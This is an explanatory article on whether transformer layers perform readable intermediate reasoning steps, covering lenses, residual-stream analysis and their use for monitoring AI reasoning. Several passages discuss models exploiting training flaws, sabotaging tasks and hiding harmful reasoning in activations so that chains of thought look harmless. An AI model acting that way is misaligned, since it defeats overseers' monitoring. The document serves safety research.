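# Do language models reason in layer-by-layer steps that a monitor could read?

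## From input to output inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code and carry out long tasks for companies. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Much of what the model computes in those layers never appears in the text it writes. Safety researchers want to know whether the layers carry out something like a series of reasoning steps, and whether a monitor (a system that examines a model's text or inner workings for signs of unwanted behaviour) could read those steps while the model is still working.

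### A forward pass

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. This lookup, called the embedding, produces one vector for each position in the text. The layers then change these vectors one after another, and researchers call the vector at a position, as it changes from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. All the numbers a model computes on a given input are its activations, and the ones that matter most for monitoring are the values of the residual stream at a particular layer and position.

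A layer has two parts. The attention part carries information between positions: at the word "it", say, attention can fetch something from the position of the noun that "it" stands for. In models that write text, attention can only look back, never ahead. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, works on one position at a time and computes something new from whatever has collected there. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, lightly simplified, layer l does the following:

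a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = FeedForward(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) is what the attention part adds, m(l) is what the feed-forward part adds, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before either part reads it. Applying the last line at every layer shows that the vector after the last layer is the embedding plus everything the layers added. Each of these terms stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite.

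After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. One run through all the layers, from embedding to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

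The model applies the unembedding only after its final layer. A researcher can also apply it after an intermediate layer to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. Readouts called lenses are based on this idea.

### Why results only travel upwards

The layers run in a fixed order, and each runs once per pass. So a result that the model computes at one layer is available only to the layers above it. (There is a small exception inside a layer, where the feed-forward part already sees what the attention part has just added.)

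"Which currency do people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" is a two-hop question, because a model has to identify an unstated fact, France, before it can get to the euro. If a model with 40 layers identifies France at layer 20, it has to find the currency in a later layer. Knowledge of currencies stored only in layer 10 would be no help, because layer 10 runs before the model has identified France. More generally, Csordás and colleagues argue that a model that solves a problem by combining the answers to sub-problems should carry out the later steps in later layers, and should use more of its layers for harder problems.

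Within the model, information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down to an earlier layer, and a longer prompt does not change this. For example, attention at layer 21 can fetch information from any earlier position, but only what that position held on entering layer 21.

Writing a token changes this, because the token joins the input at the bottom of the stack and the model runs another forward pass to predict the next one. If the model writes "France", the word is present from the first layer of the next pass, so the model can use the knowledge in layer 10. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, far less than the long list of numbers in the residual stream at a single position. But attention in the new pass can also draw on the activations at all the earlier positions, though information still cannot move down to a lower layer.

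### Written reasoning and the people who read it

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as text before its answer. At first, users got models to produce one by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains before they answer or act, and these models do much better on hard problems. The architecture explains much of this improvement. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers, so to solve a problem that needs more, it has to write some of its working as tokens and use them in later passes.

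In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without going through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. They measure length in elementary operations, like adding or multiplying two numbers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer, for example whether a rescaling step should. Formally, opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds.

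For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the upper bound on the longest chain of operations is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the chain because attention can combine many positions in parallel, whereas each token the model writes adds another full pass. The bound describes what the architecture allows, not how much of it a trained model uses.

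Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves quickly. One of these is a formal version of planning, which means choosing a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within a single pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which also models a forward pass as a circuit, tests this limit by replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens or a restatement of the question. Accuracy then falls to what one pass can achieve, which is chance level on tasks where the work is as sequential as possible.

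*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as text. It was written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a number of safety organisations. The paper compares this chain of thought to working memory, and holds that a transformer has to use it for sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can, by default, understand what it contains. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the chain and flags anything suspicious so that someone can block the action or investigate. Such monitors do catch misbehaviour, because models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks, or that set out to sabotage something, often write in plain words that they are doing so (for example, "Let's hack").

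But models need to write out their reasoning only on hard tasks. On easier ones, a model may do so just because it tends to, and that tendency can change. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless if the model does the harmful part of the reasoning in its activations, that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning without text. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, at least when the task did not require written reasoning.

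### The case for reading activations

By late 2026 several of the organisations that rely on written reasoning were warning that it might not last. Pachocki and colleagues, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), studied how different stages of model-building at OpenAI affect how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one. They call these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that as models scale, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), gave the same worry as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had changed its priorities. More of a model's thinking may happen internally without being written down, which makes methods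 that inspect activations directly more urgent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took up the subject in the same week. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence is usually text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other model used to plan them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's own tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

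Activations have some advantages as a second source. They exist whether or not the model writes anything down, and a developer that runs its own model can record every one of them exactly. The model computes all the activations behind a token before it picks that token, so a monitor that found something wrong could in principle step in before the output existed. Activations might also one day be the only record of the reasoning, because a model that reasons entirely in its internal state would leave no chain of thought to read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether new architectures of this kind will replace the ones that think in text.

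Companies already monitor activations in a limited way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first stage of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the agent's work and another that investigates. A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained to detect one property from activations. It can raise an alarm, but it gives no account of how the model got from the question to the answer. Reading the layers as a train of thought is a good deal more ambitious, and the argument that it would work has five premises:

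1. Some consequential reasoning happens inside forward passes and does not appear in the text.
2. This reasoning leaves intermediate results in the residual stream.
3. A person or a program can put those results into words.
4. The model acts on them.
5. The reading is reliable enough to catch plans and deception.

When a tool extracts the word "France" from layer 20, three claims are easy to confuse: that the model took a step there, that the step is readable, and that the answer depended on it. Each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

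A model might, for example, get from the Eiffel Tower to the euro in a single pass without ever representing "France" as a distinct step, with each layer shifting the activations slightly further towards "euro". The model would be reasoning in some sense, but there would be no intermediate result to find. Or the result might be present in a form that nobody can translate. Activations are lists of numbers, and turning them into sentences takes a tool whose output may not match what the numbers encode. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, built from two language models. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It does not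 directly reward true descriptions, though the paper reports that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on.

Reading a result from a model's activations doesn't show whether the model acts on it. The usual test is a causal intervention: changing an activation in the middle of a forward pass and watching the output. Suppose researchers replace "France" with "Japan" at layer 20. If the answer changes from the euro to the yen, the model was using what the tool found there. If the answer stays the euro, the model was getting it in some other way, even though "France" was readable at layer 20.

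The rarer the bad cases are, the more reliable a monitor needs to be. Suppose that a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations would produce about a thousand false alarms for each real case, even if it caught every real case. A readout can be very useful in the laboratory and still fall well short of the reliability that such a monitor needs.

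Some monitors need less than others. A probe for deception can work without putting anything into words, as long as what it detects correlates closely enough with deception. A monitor meant to follow a model's reasoning step by step can't rely on correlation alone, and it depends especially on the model having separate intermediate results. The residual update doesn't settle whether it has them. The long series of additions to one vector could be corrections to a single guess, or different findings that the next layers each need.

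## Refining one estimate and computing in distinct steps

On the refinement view, early layers make a rough guess at the next token, and later layers mostly improve that same guess a little at a time. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where they treat each layer as performing "an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token".

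The distinct-computation view holds that layers do different jobs and that later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes the purest case, which is typical of transformers that theorists construct by hand. Each layer writes only to parts of the residual stream that are still zero, so nothing is overwritten and every layer can read everything earlier layers wrote. Such a transformer works like a short computer program that runs its lines in order, without loops.

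These views lead to different predictions. If the layers refine one estimate, deleting one should reduce accuracy slightly, swapping two neighbours should hardly matter, and a readout from a middle layer should show a rough version of the final answer. If they compute distinct steps, deleting the layer that identifies France should prevent later layers from looking up its currency, and swapping two layers could do the same damage. A readout from a middle layer might then show "France" rather than a rough version of "euro".

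### Deleting layers from image networks

The dispute began with networks that classify images. In older ones, such as VGG, each layer's output replaced the previous layer's. Researchers pictured a hierarchy in which early layers detect edges, later ones detect shapes and the last ones detect whole objects. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, consist of blocks that add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. This change let researchers train networks with hundreds of layers.

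Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how removing parts of trained networks affected their accuracy. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing one block from a 54-block residual network usually had no noticeable effect. With ten blocks removed, the residual network still misclassified only about 20 per cent of images on a ten-class task. Its error also rose gradually as more blocks were shuffled.

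Their explanation starts from writing the sum out in full. For three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃, with input y₀, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The signal can go through or around each block, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block destroys half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG destroys its only one. Veit and colleagues therefore compare a residual network to an ensemble, which averages the answers of several models. They also found that almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of the total. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that it never used the long paths, did as well as the full one. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks are short compared with the full network's 54, but 17 blocks in a row still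 leave room for many steps.

The ensemble picture has a gap, though. If a block has learned to work on the output of the block before it, why does it still work when that block is gone? Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, answer that the blocks within a stage, meaning a run of blocks whose representations have the same dimensions, all estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others improve it, so deleting one lowers the quality of the next block's input without changing what that input means. In their notation, aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ is the value it is converging towards. They require that

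E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

where E is the average over all inputs. An estimate can be wrong on any one image, but it must not be wrong in a consistent direction.

Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The average error stayed close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage. In the fourth stage, the blocks consistently underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because if Aᵢ is the value the stage ends with, a running sum of unrelated terms would also tend to get closer to its total as fewer terms remained.

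This early version of the refinement view also allowed for distinct steps. Greff and colleagues thought the network moved to a new level of representation between stages, where the dimensions change. A transformer's residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so its architecture doesn't show where one stage might end and another begin.

### What training rewards

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. Let h be the representation that enters a block, F(h) what the block adds, and L(h) the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction would be if the network made it directly from h. For a small F(h),

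L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h

The gradient, ∂L/∂h, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The dot product is negative when the block's addition points at least partly in the opposite direction. Applying the formula at every block expresses the final loss as a starting loss plus one such dot product per block. Training lowers the final loss, so it pushes each dot product to be negative, and each block should therefore slightly improve the prediction.

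Suppose the gradient of the loss is (2, 0) and a block adds (−0.1, 0.3). The loss changes by about −0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = −0.2. The 0.3 adds nothing to this sum, so the block can write anything in the second coordinate, including an intermediate result for a later block.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's addition and the gradient, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It was negative throughout, and more so in the later blocks. But in two of the four designs they tested, the first few blocks also changed the representation drastically, adding vectors up to twice as long as their input, and deleting those blocks ruined the network. The other designs had extra layers between stages that could make such changes. The researchers concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later ones refine them. The gradient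 argument also relies on an approximation that needs small additions, so it is weakest in those early blocks.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, though this is still far larger than chance would produce in a space with millions of dimensions. Since 0.05 squared is 0.0025, at most 0.25 per cent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers therefore push the prediction in the right direction, but this push is a very small part of each update.

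### Three meanings of refinement

People who say that layers refine a prediction can mean at least three different things.

**Independent contributions.** Each layer computes some evidence from the input and adds it to the total. The prediction improves because there is more evidence, as an election forecast does when more districts report. No layer needs to use the current total. This is the meaning closest to the ensemble picture of Veit and colleagues.

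**Error correction.** A layer's output depends on the current estimate. If the estimate is too high, the layer lowers it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, one attention head in a late layer lowers that word's score, which makes the model less prone to naive copying. If researchers disable the parts that cause the excessive copying, the head has nothing to suppress, and this offsets part of the drop in the word's score.

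This kind of recovery is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families after disabling single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected. Rushing and Nanda treat self-repair as evidence for iterative refinement, since a layer that corrects the current estimate would also correct damage to that estimate.

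That doesn't require the layer to detect any damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal that four language models use to judge whether a statement is true, and measured how later components responded. Most followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and λ is the signal's strength (1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed). A component with a negative γ always pushes against the signal, and when the signal disappears, so does the push. What looks like an emergency response is the ordinary behaviour of a counterweight.

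**Repetition** means running one function again and again on its own output, as when someone finds a square root by repeatedly improving a guess. Jastrzębski and colleagues regard this as a requirement for a procedure to be "truly iterative". They ran the last block of a trained image network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the numbers from growing too large. Accuracy rose from 43 to 53 per cent on test images that the network had only just got right or wrong, but there were only about 51 of these, so the gain was roughly five images. The loss on the whole test set went up.

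They also trained a 110-layer network in which most blocks within a stage shared the same weights. It performed badly until they gave each use of a block its own normalisation settings, which brought the error down to 6.62 per cent. A 38-layer network with about as many parameters had an error of 6.99 per cent, and an ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many had an error of 6.13 per cent. Much, but not all, of what the blocks did was similar enough to share.

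An ordinary language model has different weights in every layer, so its layers can only approximately repeat the same step, though some newer networks reuse layers by design. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) runs a chosen range of layers in ordinary models more than once, without retraining, and interprets the results as consistent with refinement.

### Four layers, two possible answers

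A toy example shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart from the outside. A four-layer model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a kind of question researchers have also put to real models. The right answer is "8", and the most likely wrong answer is "6". After each layer, someone applies the unembedding and records the lead, which is the score for "8" minus the score for "6". A lead of 2.6 makes "8" about 13 times as probable as "6".

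In network A, the layers add 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 to the lead, and each would add the same amount whatever the others did. In network B, the layers add the same four numbers, but layer 2 also writes "spider" into the residual stream, and layers 3 and 4 add nothing if it is missing. In network C, every layer closes half of the gap between the current lead and 3.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
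|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after each layer | 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 | 1.50, 2.25, 2.63, 2.81 |
| Final lead without layer 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.63 |
| Final lead with layers 2 and 3 swapped | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.81 |

The readouts from A and B are identical, so anyone who saw only the first row would call both of them refinement, but only B answers the question in two steps. Deleting layer 2 lowers A's final lead by exactly the 0.7 that the layer contributed. In B, it also removes the contributions of layers 3 and 4. Network C loses much less than layer 2 normally adds (0.19 instead of 0.75), because the later layers start with a larger gap and each closes half of what remains. C has no mechanism for detecting a missing layer. Each layer adds 1.5 − 0.5x to a lead of x, so its contribution falls linearly as the lead grows, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

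The gradient test does no better than the readout. In all three networks, every layer increases the right answer's lead, so every layer's update points in a direction that lowers the loss.

What separates the networks is how the layers affect one another. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a formula that makes this precise. Leaving out a scaling factor, they expand the result of n residual blocks on an input z as

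z + Σ Fᵢ(z) + Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

The first sum contains what each layer would add if it saw only the original input. The second has a term for each pair of layers i and j, where i comes before j, that measures how much layer i's addition changes what layer j does. A network with 40 layers has 40 terms in the first sum and 780 in the second.

For network A, the first sum is 2.6 and all later terms are zero. For B, the first sum is only 1.2, because layers 3 and 4 would add nothing to the bare input, and the other 1.4 comes from interactions. For C, each layer would add 1.5 on its own, so the first sum is 6, and interactions reduce the total to 2.81 (6 − 4.5 + 1.5 − 0.19). The layers of A therefore contribute independently, the later layers of B depend on earlier ones, and the layers of C reduce one another's contributions. A prediction can improve smoothly in all three cases, so smooth improvement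 alone cannot show whether a model refines an estimate or computes in steps.

Averages can also make a model seem to refine one estimate steadily when it doesn't do so on individual inputs. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the preferred moves at each layer of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays chess. Playing strength rose with depth, from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 2268 at the end, which looks like steady refinement. But in individual positions, the layers reordered the moves rather than gradually strengthening the preference for one. In one puzzle, the preference went from queen moves to captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

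A language model's residual stream doesn't move straight to its final state either. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) ran 1,024 passages through each of six models and compared the residual stream at every layer with its own end state and those of the other passages. The number of wrong end states that were closer than the right one generally fell with depth. But new wrong end states kept becoming closer than the right one when closeness was measured by direction, which they prove can't happen on a straight path to the endpoint. This rules out the simplest picture of refinement, in which the whole vector closes in on its target as the lead does in network C. It does not establish distinct steps, since a model could also refine its estimate along a curve.

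### How both views can be right

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) describe the two views as "non-competing" hypotheses in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Both could hold if layers at different depths did different work, as in the image networks where early blocks built new representations and later ones adjusted them. A language model could likewise identify the spider in its middle layers and use its last layers to widen the lead of "8" over other answers.

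Both descriptions can also hold at a single layer, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions and a layer can treat some parts of it differently from others. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the stack tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They then calculated how the next layer responds to a small change in each of the directions in which the previous layer had written most. The responses clustered around −1, where the next layer cancels the change, and 0.5, where it increases the change by half. A single layer can therefore erase some of what the previous layer wrote while building on the rest.

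Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer produces several candidates and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the end of "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". A layer could also erase a correct result that is no longer needed, as programs do. In either case, some of what a tool finds at one layer may be gone at the next.

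The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues also turned up both patterns, this time in response to the same signal. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 pushed against the truth signal like the layers of network C. Another 16 passed it on, so that their contribution grew when the signal did, which is how layers 3 and 4 of network B respond to "spider". (The proportions say little about models in general, because the authors had picked components whose output visibly promotes or suppresses words for true and false.)

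So we can say whether a model refines one estimate or computes in distinct steps only for a particular piece of information, at a particular layer, on a particular kind of input, not for the whole model. What the readout measures also matters. After layer 2 of network B, someone who compares only the scores for "8" and "6" sees a lead of 1.2. They miss the word "spider", which is in the same vector and without which the next two layers would add nothing.

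## Predictions read from the middle layers

The refinement view became popular for language models because of what people saw when they applied the unembedding before the last layer. A pseudonymous blogger tried this on GPT-2 and described the results in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). The method, known as the logit lens, is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where h is the residual stream at some layer and position, norm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding.

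In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the first layers' readouts on a test passage were usually nonsense or a simple guess, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved, and by the middle layers the model's eventual first choice was usually among the leading candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to "oregressive". Even after a single layer, the readout almost never looked like the input token. The post suggested that GPT-2 "thinks in predictive space", turning each input into a guess at once and then refining it.

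One of the post's examples fits this badly. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word to copy it, but the lens didn't show that record as a prediction. The post warned that activations probably contain other information that scores over tokens can't reveal.

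It is a little surprising that the logit lens works at all, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing. The lens would then produce gibberish. The post gave two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. Layers that add to a vector tend to keep its coordinates the same, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But the coordinates don't have to stay the same. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer may store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

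### Training a lens to predict the output

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens fails on several other models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. It was also biased, consistently giving some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. They proposed the tuned lens, which first translates the vector into the last layer's coordinates:

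tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b is a constant that shifts it. Each layer gets its own A and b. The researchers trained these on ordinary text, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimise the average of

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the model's final distribution, q is the lens's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the model ends up certain of "euro" and the lens gives it 25 per cent, the result is 2 bits. The true next word plays no part in this training, only the model's own prediction.

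Belrose and colleagues then measured the lens's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves open. It fell from layer to layer in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and it was much lower than the logit lens's. A translation trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, so the coordinates seem to change gradually. The falling perplexity was close to ideal evidence for the refinement view, because it showed predictions starting vague and getting sharper at every layer.

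But a prediction can converge on the model's output without becoming more accurate. When Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from a random process with known probabilities. Tuned-lens readouts from early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. So if the layers are refining an estimate, it is an estimate of the model's output, which isn't always correct.

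Researchers still use both lenses, although they were developed on models that are now very old. Much of the recent evidence for refinement comes from tuned lenses.

### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded the lens's top token after every layer, and sorted these tokens by how common they are.

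In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top guesses after the first layer, but only 33 per cent of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80 per cent of these common guesses and nearly all the first-layer guesses outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common words because they have little context, and later layers replace these with words that fit the context.

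They also measured how deep in the network the eventual prediction first reached the top of the ranking. Two of the models, with 32 layers each, gave these approximate averages:

| What the model predicts | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A determiner, such as "the" | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| A noun, verb or adjective | near layer 20 | near layer 20 |
| A fact one token long | layer 15 | layer 20 |
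| The first token of a longer fact | layer 25 | layer 25 |

For three-token facts, such as "New York City" as the location of the Statue of Liberty, Pythia's prediction of the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New", the remaining tokens are much easier to predict. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options (such as the letters A to D) became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half.

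Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more of their depth for harder predictions. This is probably true as a broad tendency, but the order in the table doesn't strictly follow difficulty. In Pythia, one-token facts appeared in earlier layers than ordinary nouns and verbs. Longer facts also took more layers than short ones only when the models answered correctly.

The early arrival of "the" is partly an artifact of the measurement. If the lens shows "the" by default in the early layers, every sentence that continues with "the" will count as settled early, even if the match is a coincidence.

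Other measurements support the tendency, though not strongly. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that examples the model had taken longer to learn in training tended to settle at later layers, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across eleven tasks. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to test whether wrong answers settle later than right ones. The correlation was positive in 97 per cent of cases, but below 0.3 in 80 per cent of them, so a monitor couldn't learn much about a single answer from how late it settled.

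### Is a replaced guess a refined one?

If four out of five early guesses are later replaced, "refinement" may seem the wrong word, since changing "the" to "volcano", for example, doesn't refine the first guess.

Looking only at the top guess exaggerates how much the prediction has changed, though. If one layer lowers the probability of "the" from 6 to 5 per cent and raises that of "river" from 5 to 6 per cent, the top guess changes but the distribution hardly does. A weather forecaster who starts from the seasonal average and adjusts it as reports come in is refining a forecast, even if the most likely outcome changes from sun to rain. Guess-then-refine fits this statistical sense of "refine" quite well.

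Later layers don't necessarily use the early prediction. They could compute "volcano" directly from the context, without using the fact that "the" was ahead, and raise its score above that of "the". The layers' contributions would then be independent. Only a causal intervention that removed the early prediction could show whether it affects what later layers compute.

The early guess may come from the lens rather than the model. Suppose "the" is the right next word 5 per cent of the time and every other word is rarer. A forecaster who knows nothing about the sentence should always give "the" a probability of 5 per cent. "The" will then be the top guess in every sentence, even though its average probability is exactly right. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model without context does best to guess common words, but so does a lens that can't extract anything from an early layer. Training pushes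 such a lens towards the average of the model's outputs, because that is the fixed prediction with the lowest average KL divergence from them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix A did almost nothing, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b, which is the same for every input.

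Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on whether the lens itself favours common words. In the first, the average probability the lens gave to common tokens in early layers matched the model's final output. This doesn't help much, because an uninformed lens would pass the same check. For the second, which is better evidence, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training objective cut by a factor of a thousand, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers.

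Results from newer models also suggest that early readouts contain some information about the input. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the lens's top prediction matched the model's final choice at roughly 20 to 33 per cent of positions. A lens that always predicted "the" would match far less often, because "the" makes up only 4 or 5 per cent of the text Gupta and colleagues counted. The trained lenses must therefore be using something about the input, even if it is only the word just before the one being predicted.

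### How a lens can get ahead of the model

The logit lens gave very different results on the same Qwen and OLMo models. It matched the final choice about 1 per cent of the time in the first fifth of the layers, 3 to 10 per cent in the long middle stretch, and 30 to 50 per cent in roughly the last fifth. The trained lens had reached about 56 per cent in the middle stretch. The models therefore seem to approach their answers steadily when read with the trained lens, but to reach them only near the end when read with the logit lens.

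Lombardo and colleagues think the predictive information is there from the start, in directions the unembedding can't read. They may well be right, but information from which someone could predict the answer isn't the answer itself.

Take the question about the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands. Suppose a model finds France at layer 20 and the euro at layer 30. At layer 10, its residual stream contains only the Eiffel Tower and the fact that the question is about a currency. A tuned lens for layer 10 has been fitted to a great deal of text, so its matrix can link each of these directly to likely outputs:

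| | "euro" | "Paris" | "yen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the Eiffel Tower | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Score from the currency question | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 |

With only these three tokens in the vocabulary, softmax gives "euro" a probability of 79 per cent. The lens shows the right answer twenty layers before the model computes it, and France never appears. At a later layer, where more information is available, the lens would give "euro" a higher probability. The readouts would converge smoothly even though the model worked in two distinct steps.

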